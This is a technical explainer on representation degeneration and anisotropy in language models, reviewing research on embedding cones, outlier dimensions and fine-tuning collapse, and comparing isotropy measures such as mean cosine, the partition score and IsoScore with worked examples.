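# Representation degeneration in fine-tuned language models, and isotropy regularisation as a remedy

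## What it means for a model's representations to degenerate

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called vectors or representations, and computes its output from them. In representation degeneration, these vectors crowd into a narrow region of the available space. Some researchers think this crowding makes a model worse at new tasks, and that isotropy regularisation can prevent it by adding a term to the training loss that favours vectors spread evenly in every direction.

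The words "degeneration" and "collapse" cover several findings, about different vectors at different stages of training. One concerns the word embeddings of text generators, another the internal vectors of ordinary pretrained models, and another the information that a model loses during fine-tuning. (Degeneration also has a meaning unrelated to geometry: the bland or looping text that *MixCE* (2023) discusses.)

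### The basic vocabulary

A transformer, the network design used in BERT, GPT-2 and most language models since, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector for each one, called its word embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors around it. BERT-base, the 2018 Google model used in much of this research, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, one for each dimension.

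A pretrained model has already learned from a large body of general text, BERT mainly by predicting hidden words and GPT-2 by predicting the next word. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative requires a single vector for each review, called the sentence vector. This is usually either the vector of a special token that BERT places at the start of every input or the average of all the token vectors. A small new layer, the classification head, multiplies the sentence vector by a table of weights and turns the result into one probability per label. The cross-entropy loss for each prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Fine-tuning lowers this loss step by step on the labelled reviews, usually by changing the pretrained layers as well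 as the head. Keeping information about grammar, for example, does not lower the loss if grammar does not help to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

The sentence vectors of all the reviews form a cloud in 768 dimensions, and the covariance matrix describes its shape. This 768-by-768 table has the variance of each dimension on the diagonal and, everywhere else, how much two dimensions vary together. Rescaling every dimension to variance one turns the table into the correlation matrix. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are the variances along the cloud's own perpendicular axes. The cloud is isotropic if they are all equal and anisotropic if a few are much larger than the rest.

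Variance can concentrate in one direction because dimensions are correlated or because their variances are unequal, and a penalty on correlations addresses only the first case. With two dimensions that each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix are 1.9 and 0.1, so one diagonal direction holds 95 percent of the variance. If the dimensions are uncorrelated but have variances of 99 and 1, a single direction holds 99 percent of the variance, but the correlation matrix is the identity, so the penalty has no effect.

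### Word embeddings in a narrow cone

Gao, He and colleagues (2019) introduced the term "representation degeneration problem" in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*. They trained a transformer to translate English into German and examined its word embeddings. In a two-dimensional projection the embeddings lay in a narrow cone, and almost every pair of words had a positive cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles). Embeddings from Word2Vec, an older method that learns one fixed vector per word, spread out around the origin.

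Their explanation starts from weight tying, the common practice of using the same embeddings for input words and for choosing the output word. To choose a word, the model multiplies its final vector for the context, h, with each word's embedding and turns the scores into probabilities. Each training step moves the correct word's embedding towards h and every other embedding away from h, in proportion to the probability the model gave that word. Even a word as common as "is" makes up only about 1 percent of their dataset, and a rare word is almost never the correct answer, so nearly all its updates push its embedding away from h.

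Training pushes a word's vector away from the vectors of contexts in which it doesn't occur. If the context vectors pointed in all directions, many of these pushes would cancel. But if they all lie on one side of some plane through the origin, some directions point away from every context vector at once, and a word that never occurs can lower the loss indefinitely by moving along one of them. These directions form a single convex cone, and the rare words cluster inside it.

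Gao and colleagues proved that such directions exist exactly when the convex hull of the context vectors (the smallest convex region that holds them all) does not contain the origin. They argued that this is nearly always the case in practice because of layer normalisation, which standardises each vector, then multiplies every dimension by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. The hull can then contain the origin only if the ratios of bias to scale add up to exactly zero, and nothing in ordinary training pushes the sum to that value.

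To remedy this, they added the average cosine similarity between embeddings to the loss. The embeddings spread out, and the BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, rose from 27.30 to 28.38. This fits the idea that the cone did harm, though the penalty may have helped for other reasons. In *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* (2020), Zhang, Gao and colleagues proved that the cosine penalty is not sufficient, because degeneration remains likely under certain conditions. For example, if half the embeddings point in one direction and the other half in the opposite direction, the similarities cancel and the penalty reaches its lowest possible value, even though every embedding lies on a single line.

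Gao and colleagues trained their translation model from scratch rather than fine-tuning it, and the mechanism they describe depends on a vocabulary of thousands of mostly rare words. A sentiment classifier chooses between only two labels, so showing that fine-tuning narrows the range of directions its vectors point in requires a different argument.

### Pretrained vectors that already point the same way

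In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine similarity between the vectors of randomly chosen words in each layer of pretrained BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo (which has no self-attention). The average would be zero if the vectors were spread evenly over all directions. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer, where even unrelated words had nearly parallel vectors. In all three models, the vectors were anisotropic, or unevenly spread, in every layer above the input.

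This happened before any fine-tuning, so a narrow cloud of representations in a fine-tuned model is not evidence that fine-tuning narrowed it unless someone also measured the model beforehand.

Mean cosine also differs from isotropy in the covariance sense. Adding the same large vector to every point in a cloud moves all the cosines towards 1 but leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) continued the pretraining of nine open models (Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3) on African languages. With a cosine penalty, the mean cosine in the last layer of Qwen 3 8B fell by 0.691, but its score on a covariance-based measure of isotropy was unchanged to three decimal places.

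### Outlier dimensions

Much of the effect Ethayarajh reported comes from very few dimensions. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) split cosine similarity into each dimension's contribution and found that between one and five "rogue dimensions" dominated it in every transformer they tested. In two layers of XLNet, a single dimension accounted for at least 99 percent of the average similarity. In the final layer, that dimension had a mean value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.08. They concluded that the narrow cone is an artefact of cosine's sensitivity to a few extreme values, and that rescaling each dimension largely corrects for it.

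Whether these dimensions matter to the model is less clear. Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension in one layer to zero at a time, and the dimensions that dominated cosine similarity were not the ones that most changed the model's predictions. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) took two dimensions of BERT-base with unusually large normalisation weights and zeroed those weights in all 12 layers, 48 in total. The language-modelling loss rose from 2.30 to 4.53, compared with 2.31 when they zeroed 48 random weights. The fine-tuned model also lost 44 points on a sentence-similarity task. But when they disabled both dimensions before fine-tuning, no task lost more than 2.9 points, so the model could learn to do nearly as well without them.

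Outlier dimensions seem partly to encode word frequency. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, linked the outliers in BERT-type models to token frequency. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, examined the last layer of eight newer models and found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in each, out of several thousand. Zeroing the 12 in Llama 3 8B cut its next-word accuracy from 49.2 to 41.8 percent and made it predict a wider range of words, because the outliers had been favouring common ones such as "in" and "and". Five of the eight models behaved this way, but zeroing the outliers had little effect on OPT-13B and Gemma 9B.

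Massive activations are single values hundreds or thousands of times the typical size, at one particular token position. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes them from outlier dimensions, and Macocco and colleagues found none in the last layers they studied. They are still relevant to whether the lopsidedness of vectors is accidental and can be removed. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers, where massive activations reappeared. On the other hand, *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose makers avoided the usual outliers by choosing a different optimiser, the rule that sets the size of each training step.

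Models differ a good deal in how unevenly the variance of their representations is spread, so a result from one model is a poor guide to the next. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that one or two directions hold 50 to 90 percent of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and GPT-2, while Llama 3 8B needs hundreds at every depth. Across the models in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026), the largest single dimension held between 1 and 17 percent of the variance, with an average of about 9 percent.

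### Does self-attention cause it?

The older explanation for anisotropy inside pretrained models is that the loss pushes the embeddings of rare words in one direction and the model's other vectors follow. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, using models that build their vectors from characters or bytes and so should not be affected by rare tokens in the same way. All of them were strongly anisotropic in at least one layer. So were speech transformers, which had a mean cosine similarity of at least 0.2 in every layer. Most convolutional image networks, which generally don't use self-attention, were close to isotropic.

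An untrained layer with BERT's initial settings produced outputs slightly more similar to one another than its inputs were. Adding a common vector to all the inputs made attention concentrate on fewer tokens. In saved checkpoints from BERT training runs, the average "query" and the average "key" (the two vectors whose product sets how much one token attends to another) became more aligned, pointing in either similar or opposite directions, while attention became more concentrated. On this account, a direction shared by the representations helps the model concentrate its attention.

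Godey and colleagues acknowledge that they show a correlation and do not prove that sharp attention requires anisotropy. Their results also call for caution because two of their own vision transformers, ViT and MiT, had low mean cosines, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that anisotropy is inherent, and because a single rogue dimension can dominate mean cosine.

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, return to word frequency and training dynamics as explanations for anisotropy. They followed word embeddings through the training of several models and found that in the Pythia and SmolLM2 families, frequent words strayed less from their average position than rare ones (a correlation of about −0.5 with log frequency). The pattern was weak in EuroBERT. They also found that the gradients, which guide each training update, fell disproportionately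 along a small set of directions already prominent in the model's activations, which would increase any existing anisotropy. These findings don't rule out a contribution from self-attention, and the question is open.

Some of the anisotropy appears to be useful, so removing it during fine-tuning could make the model worse.

### Information lost in fine-tuning

In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) defined representational collapse as the loss of general-purpose information from a pretrained model's vectors during fine-tuning, until little remains beyond what the immediate task and its training set require. This definition does not refer to the vectors' angles or variances. They tested for collapse by training simple classifiers for other tasks on the frozen vectors of fine-tuned models, and the vectors from standard fine-tuning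 did worse than those from gentler methods.

They also explained that the distance between old and new vectors doesn't measure the damage, because adding a constant to every vector moves them all without destroying any information. Narrowing doesn't measure it either. Shrinking one direction of the cloud a thousandfold makes the cloud far more anisotropic, but a linear classifier can multiply that direction by a thousand and recover everything in it. The information disappears only if the direction shrinks to nothing or becomes too small to distinguish from noise, though a classifier with little data or a limit on its weights will struggle sooner. Conversely, a well-spread cloud can be full of noise.

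### The claim in four links

The case for penalising correlated dimensions during fine-tuning combines these findings into one argument. Any step could be wrong even if the others are right, so each needs to be examined separately.

1. Fine-tuning narrows the sentence vectors. The evidence has to compare the same model before and after, since pretrained vectors are anisotropic to begin with.
2. The narrowing loses information. A change in the eigenvalues cannot establish this without a test of what a classifier can still extract.
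3. The loss hurts generalisation. A sentiment model that has forgotten some grammar may classify new reviews perfectly well and suffer only when someone reuses it for another task.
4. A penalty on correlation prevents the loss. It has to preserve content that plain fine-tuning would destroy, and a tidier correlation matrix does not guarantee that.

Geometric penalties have had mixed results so far. Meyer and Buys cite earlier studies in which reducing degeneration improved performance and others in which it made no difference or did harm.

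## Measuring how widely the representations spread

Testing whether fine-tuning narrows the spread of sentence vectors requires measuring that spread on the same sentences before and after training. Researchers mostly use mean cosine similarity, the partition score, the share of variance in the top few directions, or IsoScore. These measures can give completely different results for the same vectors, because mean cosine similarity depends on where the vectors are centred, and the partition score depends on both their centre and their lengths.

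The formulas below use n vectors of d numbers each (d = 768 in BERT-base). Centring means subtracting the average vector from every vector, which moves the cloud of vectors to the origin without changing its shape. The covariance matrix has eigenvalues v₁ to v_d, ordered from largest to smallest, and its eigenvectors are the cloud's principal directions.

### Mean cosine similarity

The measure is the average cosine over pairs of different vectors. The cosine of two vectors x and y is x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), where x·y is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries and ‖x‖ is the length of x. Ethayarajh estimated the average from 1,000 randomly sampled words, and *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) estimated it from 10,000 random pairs of code samples per layer.

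Sampling pairs isn't necessary. Scale every vector to length 1 and let u be the average of the results. Then

mean cosine = (n‖u‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

With thousands of vectors, the mean cosine between pairs is almost exactly ‖u‖², the squared length of the average of the normalised vectors. It therefore measures how far the vectors point in the same direction, but gives very little information about how they spread around that direction.

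Take the four points (11,1), (11,−1), (9,1) and (9,−1), the corners of a square centred on (10,0). Seen from the origin they all lie in nearly the same direction, and their mean cosine is 0.99. But each dimension has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated, so the cloud is perfectly isotropic. The points (±10,±1) are the corners of a rectangle around the origin, ten times as wide as it is high, with 99 percent of the variance along one direction. Their mean cosine is −0.33, which anyone using cosine as a test of isotropy would read as no narrowing at all. (The value is negative because the formula gives −1/(n − 1) when u is zero. With thousands of points it would be about 0.)

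*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports mean cosines between 0.86 and 0.99 at the layers it examined in 21 models. Cosines this high are good evidence that the vectors share a large component, but not that they form a narrow cloud. The mean-norm ratio, which *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages* computes alongside the cosine, measures the shared component more directly. It is the length of the average vector divided by the average length of the vectors, and it is near 1 when one direction dominates and near 0 when the vectors cancel out.

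Timkey and van Schijndel traced high cosine similarities to rogue dimensions by averaging each dimension's contribution, xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), over many pairs of representations x and y.

Centring the vectors first does not make average cosine a good measure of isotropy. *Capacity Constraints and the Multilingual Penalty for Lexical Disambiguation* (2026), which notes that the field has no agreed measure of isotropy, centres and normalises the token vectors within each sentence and then averages their cosine distances. But centring removes the mean, which is nearly all that an average cosine measures. The result then depends largely on the number of tokens and on whether the longer vectors happen to lie on one side.

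### The partition score

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, built a score from a quantity in an earlier theory of word embeddings. For any direction c (a vector of length 1), project every vector onto c and add up the exponentials:

Z(c) = exp(c·x₁) + … + exp(c·xₙ)

partition score = smallest Z(c) / largest Z(c)

If the vectors spread evenly around the origin, Z(c) is roughly the same in every direction and the score is close to 1. Z cannot be computed in every direction, so Mu and Viswanath evaluated it only along the eigenvectors of the uncentred data, and most later users have done the same. *SemPA* (2026) still uses this version for the sentence vectors of large language models.

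The exponential makes the score depend on the length of the vectors. For a centred, roughly bell-shaped cloud, Z(c) is about n times exp(half the variance along c), so the score is about exp(−(v₁ − v_d)/2). The score therefore depends on the difference between the largest and smallest variances, not their ratio, and shortening all the vectors by the same factor raises it. For example, the points (±2,0) and (0,±1) have a partition score of 0.53. Dividing every coordinate by ten raises the score to 0.99, although the cloud keeps the same shape.

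Vector length affects published comparisons of isotropy scores. Mu and Viswanath report a score of 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe, both sets of fixed word embeddings. The GloVe vectors are about four times as long on average (8.30 against 2.04), so an unknown part of the gap is due to length. After they subtracted the mean and removed the top two or three directions, the scores rose to 0.95 for word2vec and 0.6 for GloVe, but removing directions also shortens the vectors, which may explain part of the rise.

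The score also depends on the position of the cloud, and in one experiment centring the cloud reversed the apparent effect of fine-tuning. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to judge how similar two sentences are. Before centring, fine-tuning raised the partition score from 0.0000025 to 0.00033, so it seemed to make the space more isotropic. After centring, fine-tuning lowered the score from 0.083 to 0.0061, so it seemed to make the space less isotropic. In BERT, fine-tuning raised the score both before and after centring.

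Durdy, Gaultois and colleagues (2023), in *Metrics for quantifying isotropy in high dimensional unsupervised clustering tasks*, remove the dependence on position and scale by centring the vectors and dividing them by their average length before computing Z. They also point out that trying only some directions gives an upper bound on the score, because the true minimum can only be lower and the true maximum higher. But the corrected score nearly always falls in a narrow band near 1. For a high-dimensional bell-shaped cloud whose widest direction holds 10 percent of the variance, it is still about 0.95. Durdy and colleagues treat changes of around 0.001 as notable.

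They suggest replacing the eigenvectors with random directions to reduce computation, and *CASE* (2025) does this for sentence embeddings with 1,000 directions. This is close to useless for vectors of BERT's size, because random directions in 768 dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any particular axis. Even the best aligned of 1,000 picks up only about 1.4 percent of the variance along that axis, so a single dominant direction would barely change the score.

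### The share of variance in the top directions

The explained variance of the top k directions is

(v₁ + … + v_k) / (v₁ + … + v_d)

This measure ignores position and scale if the vectors are centred first. Ethayarajh's version uses the singular values of the table of vectors without subtracting the mean, so the first direction mostly follows the mean. For the square at (10,0), the top direction then holds 99 percent of the total instead of the correct 50.

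The weakness of the top-k variance share is the choice of k. Suppose one cloud of representations in 768 dimensions has half its variance in one direction and the rest spread evenly over the other 767, while another has its variance split equally between two directions. The top-1 share is 50 percent for both. The top-2 share separates them, but no single k works for every model, and the same k covers a different fraction of the directions in 768 and 4,096 dimensions.

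Fixing the share of variance and letting k vary can also mislead. *A Systematic Comparison* examined a measure of how much a model shares its representations between languages, which first discards the directions with little variance. In every model that scored high, only two directions remained at the layer with the peak score, whether the model had 1,024 dimensions or 5,120. Discarding the other directions had removed the information about which language a token belonged to, so the high score resulted from that step and not from any sharing.

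*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of total variance held by the single largest dimension. Across 19 models with up to seven billion parameters, this share correlated with how much other similarity measures outperformed cosine at matching human judgements of sentence similarity (rank correlation 0.86). The best alternative beat cosine by an average of 0.055 in Spearman correlation in the nine models where the share exceeded 0.01, and by 0.001 in the other ten. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine closed most of the gap in the models whose representations had been crowded together.

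This measure takes little compute and is useful for detecting rogue dimensions. But it is calculated from the model's original dimensions rather than the principal directions, so it cannot detect correlation between dimensions. For the earlier example of two dimensions with a correlation of 0.9, it gives 50 percent, the lowest possible value, although one diagonal direction accounts for 95 percent of the variance. So this measure alone can't show whether a model needs a decorrelation penalty or whether the penalty has worked.

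### IsoScore and the participation ratio

Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*, proposed a measure that uses only the covariance matrix. It takes five steps:

1. Find the principal directions and the variances v₁ to v_d along them.
2. Rescale this list of variances so that its length is √d, the length of a list of d ones. Call the result w.
3. Compute the isotropy defect, δ = ‖w − 1‖ / √(2(d − √d)), where 1 stands for the list of ones. The denominator is the largest distance possible, so δ is 0 for an isotropic cloud and 1 for a line.
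4. Convert the defect into a number of dimensions in use, k = (d − δ²(d − √d))² / d.
5. Rescale k, which runs from 1 to d, so that the score runs from 0 to 1: IsoScore = (k − 1) / (d − 1).

Most of this cancels out. Write P for the participation ratio,

P = (v₁ + … + v_d)² / (v₁² + … + v_d²)

The squares of the entries of w add up to d, and the entries themselves add up to √(dP). So the squared distance ‖w − 1‖² is d − 2√(dP) + d, or 2(d − √(dP)). Dividing by 2(d − √d) gives δ², and therefore δ²(d − √d) = d − √(dP). The bracket in step 4 is then just √(dP), so k = dP/d = P, and

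IsoScore = (P − 1) / (d − 1)

The number of dimensions in use, k, therefore equals the participation ratio, P. The values that Rudman and colleagues report match this, apart from sampling error. For example, two dimensions with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 have eigenvalues of 1.8 and 0.2, so P is 1.22 and IsoScore should be 0.22. They measured 0.216 on 100,000 sampled points.

The short form makes the score easier to compute because P can be found without computing the eigenvalues. Their sum is the sum of the covariance matrix's diagonal, and the sum of their squares is the sum of the squares of all its entries. The short form also makes small scores easier to interpret. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, report last-layer scores of 0.004 to 0.007 for three BERT-type models they fine-tuned on film reviews with a cosine penalty. In 768 dimensions, those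 scores correspond to a participation ratio of about 4 to 6.

The measures compare as follows on the small examples.

| Points | Mean cosine | Partition score | Top-1 share | P | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (11,±1), (9,±1) | 0.99 | 0.00005 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| (±10,±1) | −0.33 | 0.0001 | 99% | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| (±2,0), (0,±1) | −0.33 | 0.53 | 80% | 1.47 | 0.47 |
| (±0.2,0), (0,±0.1) | −0.33 | 0.99 | 80% | 1.47 | 0.47 |

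Mean cosine measures the representations' shared mean, and it gives the same value for three clouds even though two of them differ in shape. The partition score depends on position and length as well as shape. IsoScore depends only on shape and, unlike the top-1 share, uses all the variances.

IsoScore also has weaknesses. Because P squares the variances, one outlier dimension can dominate the score. If 767 dimensions have variance 1 and one has variance 100, P is about 70 and IsoScore is 0.09, although the cloud is perfectly isotropic apart from that single dimension. The score also changes little when a narrow direction disappears, unlike scores that use the geometric mean of the eigenvalues. Finally, it depends only on the covariance matrix. Rudman and colleagues note that a round ball and a cube both score 1. Several tight, well-separated clusters would also score 1 if their centres spread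 evenly enough.

A low IsoScore also doesn't show whether correlation or unequal variance is to blame. The remedy is to compute it twice, once on the covariance matrix and once on the correlation matrix. On the correlation matrix the participation ratio becomes

P = d / (1 + (d − 1)r²)

where r² is the average squared correlation between two different dimensions. With 768 dimensions and typical correlations of only 0.1, P falls from 768 to 89. Slight correlations everywhere can narrow a cloud a great deal, even if no pair of dimensions looks strongly related.

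Finally, two different formulas are called IsoScore. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) describes one that takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the variance shares and a uniform distribution, divides it by log d, and subtracts the result from 1. This is a valid measure, but it differs from the one Rudman and colleagues defined. A cloud that uses half of 768 dimensions equally scores 0.50 on the original formula and 0.90 on this one, so a reported IsoScore means little unless the formula is also given.

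### How Rudman and colleagues tested the measures

They listed six conditions that a measure of isotropy should meet and checked five measures against them on synthetic point clouds, most of which had 100,000 points. The fifth estimates intrinsic dimension, which is the dimension of the possibly curved surface on which the points lie.

| Condition | Mean cosine | Partition score | Intrinsic dimension | Explained variance | IsoScore |
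|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the position of the cloud | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Ignores a common rescaling of the variances | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Falls as one variance grows | no | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ignores rotation | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Rises in line with the number of dimensions used | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Reflects the whole cloud when a line runs through a ball | no | yes | yes | no | yes |

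IsoScore's success on every test is less impressive because Rudman and colleagues derived the test conditions from the definition of isotropy that IsoScore uses. Under that definition, the covariance matrix is proportional to the identity, and IsoScore computes the distance from that state. The tests still fairly show that the other measures capture something else.

One of the failures is probably a coding error. Rotating a centred cloud rotates its eigenvectors too, so every projection c·x stays the same, and the partition score along those eigenvectors must too. Rudman and colleagues nevertheless obtained 0.445 for a two-dimensional cloud and 0.673 and 0.669 for two rotated copies. The expected value is 0.45 for all three. Evaluating Z along the rows of the eigenvector matrix instead of its columns, an easy mistake, can produce 0.67 for both copies. The objections about position and length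 don't depend on this error.

They then measured the word vectors of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller copy of BERT) on Wikipedia text. IsoScore was below 0.18 in every layer, which corresponds to a participation ratio of at most about 139 out of 768. IsoScore did not fall significantly from early to late layers, whereas earlier work using cosines had concluded that deeper layers are less isotropic. The mean of each dimension in GPT-2's vectors ranged from −32 to 198, so cosine-based measures mostly reflected these nonzero means.

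Their mean cosines were also lower than in earlier studies. They used 250,000 pairs, where others had used as few as 1,000, and attributed the difference to sampling noise. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain a large gap. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the standard error of an average over 1,000 independent pairs is at most about 0.03. The choice of text or tokens seems a likelier cause.

### The small-sample trap

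A serious practical weakness of IsoScore is that small samples cap its value. Because n centred points span at most n − 1 directions, the covariance matrix of 32 sentences has at most 31 eigenvalues above zero. P is therefore at most 31, and in 768 dimensions IsoScore cannot exceed 30/767, or about 0.04. Since 32 is a common batch size in fine-tuning, IsoScore computed on training batches of that size will look like collapse even for a perfectly isotropic model.

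Having more samples than dimensions removes the hard ceiling, but chance correlations still bias P downward. Two unrelated dimensions measured on n sentences have an average squared correlation of about 1/(n − 1). Substituting this into the formula for P gives the score an isotropic cloud would appear to have. With 768 dimensions, that score is about 0.50 instead of 1 for 768 sentences, 0.91 for 7,680, and 0.99 for 76,800.

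Rudman and Eickhoff simulated a cloud in 768 dimensions whose true IsoScore was 0.86, and found that samples with not much more than 768 points systematically scored too low. In response, they proposed a version of IsoScore that mixes in a covariance matrix from a larger sample. They also warned that the partition score has the same problem, because it too depends on estimated principal directions.

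How many sentences are enough depends on the cloud. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derived an approximate law for the participation ratio. When every dimension of the vectors is available, as it is in an open language model, the law becomes

1/measured P ≈ 1/n + 1/true P

The sample has to be large compared with the true participation ratio, but not necessarily compared with the dimension d. If the true value is 20, a sample of 1,000 sentences gives an estimate of about 19.6, which is close enough for most purposes. If it is 300, the same sample gives about 231. The bias is largest when the vectors are most spread out, so a small sample understates the effect of any remedy that spreads them.

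Chun and colleagues also offer a corrected estimator. The denominator of P amounts to an average of squared dot products between pairs of centred vectors. A vector's product with itself is always large, and in a small sample these self-pairs make up much of the average. The corrected estimator averages only over terms in which no sample repeats. They tested it on the 4,096-dimensional last-token vectors of Llama 3, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages. When computed from a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was far too low, though it rose and fell across the layers in roughly the right pattern. The corrected estimate barely changed with sample size.

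Noise can have the opposite effect and inflate the participation ratio. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes how this happens when each row of the data is an average, for instance of one word's vectors over many contexts, because the remaining estimation error is about equal in all directions. In that work, the variance behind this error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, enough to distort a comparison between them. The paper corrects for this by splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the ratio from the covariance between the halves, since their errors don't correlate.

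### What to record

Spread is best measured on the sentence vectors that enter the classification head, extracted the same way before and after fine-tuning. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that in most layers of BERT and RoBERTa the [CLS] vectors were much more anisotropic than the token vectors as a whole, so comparing token vectors before with [CLS] vectors after would show a narrowing even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. Measuring a middle layer as well helps show whether the change is confined to the last layer, which would leave the rest of the model intact for reuse.

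*Text.* Both models are run on the same sentences, none of them from the training set, with dropout (the random zeroing of values during training) switched off. One set of sentences comes from the task and another from general text. Film reviews alone reveal only the directions in which film reviews differ, and a model's representations could narrow sharply on other text without any sign of it in the reviews.

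*Sample size.* For BERT-base, 10,000 sentences are a sensible default, and a few thousand are enough if P turns out to be below about 50. In *From Topology to Retrieval*, Rottach, Rudman and colleagues (2025) checked how stable each measure was and chose 500,000 vectors for IsoScore and 50,000 for pairwise similarity, for models with up to 4,096 dimensions. A quick check is to recompute P on half the sentences. If P changes by an amount comparable to the effect of interest, the measurement needs more text or the corrected estimator. The corrected estimator is also the better choice when the task has only a few hundred examples.

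The numbers worth recording are n and d, the mean-norm ratio, the top-1 and top-10 shares, the share of the largest single dimension, and P and IsoScore for both the covariance and the correlation matrix. Saving the full list of eigenvalues also helps, because it takes up almost no space and most new measures can be computed from it later. Rottach and colleagues, two of whom helped to create IsoScore, combine 15 measures of an embedding space. The combination predicted search quality better than any single measure they compared it with, including IsoScore.

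Isotropy is best measured over several fine-tuning runs with different random seeds, because a difference between two single runs may come only from the seed. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that the seed changed their isotropy values, though not the ordering of pretrained, fine-tuned and [CLS] vectors.

If IsoScore is low on the covariance matrix but high on the correlation matrix, the representations spread unevenly because the dimensions have unequal variances, and there is little correlation for a decorrelation penalty to reduce. If it is low on both, the dimensions are correlated and the penalty may help.

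## Why training a classifier narrows the representations

Fine-tuning BERT lowered isotropy in one study and raised it in another. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022), the partition score of BERT's sentence vectors fell from about 0.96 to 0.71 after training on intent classification, the task of recognising what a user wants from a short message. When Rajaee and Pilehvar trained BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, the partition score of its token vectors rose from 0.000011 to 0.0041, though the vectors were still very unevenly distributed.

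The numbers are not comparable, and neither pair alone is enough to tell how the shape of the cloud of representations changed. A better reason to expect narrowing is that when a model learns to sort texts into K classes, the loss moves each sentence vector along at most K − 1 directions. With two classes, such as positive and negative sentiment, that is a single line.

### Why the measurements disagree

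The two experiments differ in the task, in the vectors scored (whole sentences or single tokens), and probably in how the researchers processed the vectors before scoring them. Centring alone can reverse the result. Rajaee and Pilehvar also sorted the vectors into 27 clusters, centred each cluster separately and scored them again.

| Vectors | Pretrained | After similarity training |
|---|---|---|
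| BERT, unchanged | 0.000011 | 0.0041 |
| BERT, centred | 0.00011 | 0.0066 |
| BERT, centred within each cluster | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa, centred within each cluster | 0.69 | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning made BERT's token vectors more isotropic when measured around one common centre, but less isotropic around the centres of their clusters. Much of the pretrained model's unevenness lay between clusters, some of which reflected word frequency. Rajaee and Pilehvar found that these clusters faded during fine-tuning.

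Vector length probably explains why the sentence vectors scored so much higher. For a centred, roughly bell-shaped cloud of vectors, the partition score is about exp(−(v₁ − v_d)/2), so any score implies a gap between the largest and smallest variance. The score of 0.00011 for centred pretrained BERT implies a gap of about 18, and a score of 0.96 implies one of about 0.08. Sentence vectors from the same pretrained model are unlikely to be 200 times closer to isotropic on this scale. *IsoBN* (2020) plotted the standard deviation of each dimension of pretrained [CLS] vectors and the correlations between dimensions. It reports that the standard deviations vary widely and the dimensions correlate strongly, which seems inconsistent with a near-perfect score.

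The most likely explanation for the short vectors is that the researchers had divided each one by its own length. The same group's code for classifying new intents does this before fitting a classifier. The README for the 2022 code lists the scripts that report isotropy but does not mention rescaling, so this remains an inference.

If the vectors did have length 1, they were less isotropic than the two scores seem to show. Their variances across the 768 dimensions add up to at most 1, so a gap of 0.08 means that the widest direction held at least 8 percent of the variance, about 60 times its share in an isotropic cloud. The partition score also has a lower bound. Every projection of a unit vector lies between −1 and 1, so if the projections average zero, the average of their exponentials lies between 1 and cosh(1), or 1.54. The partition score therefore cannot drop below 0.65, even when every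 vector sits on one line, and 0.71 is close to that minimum.

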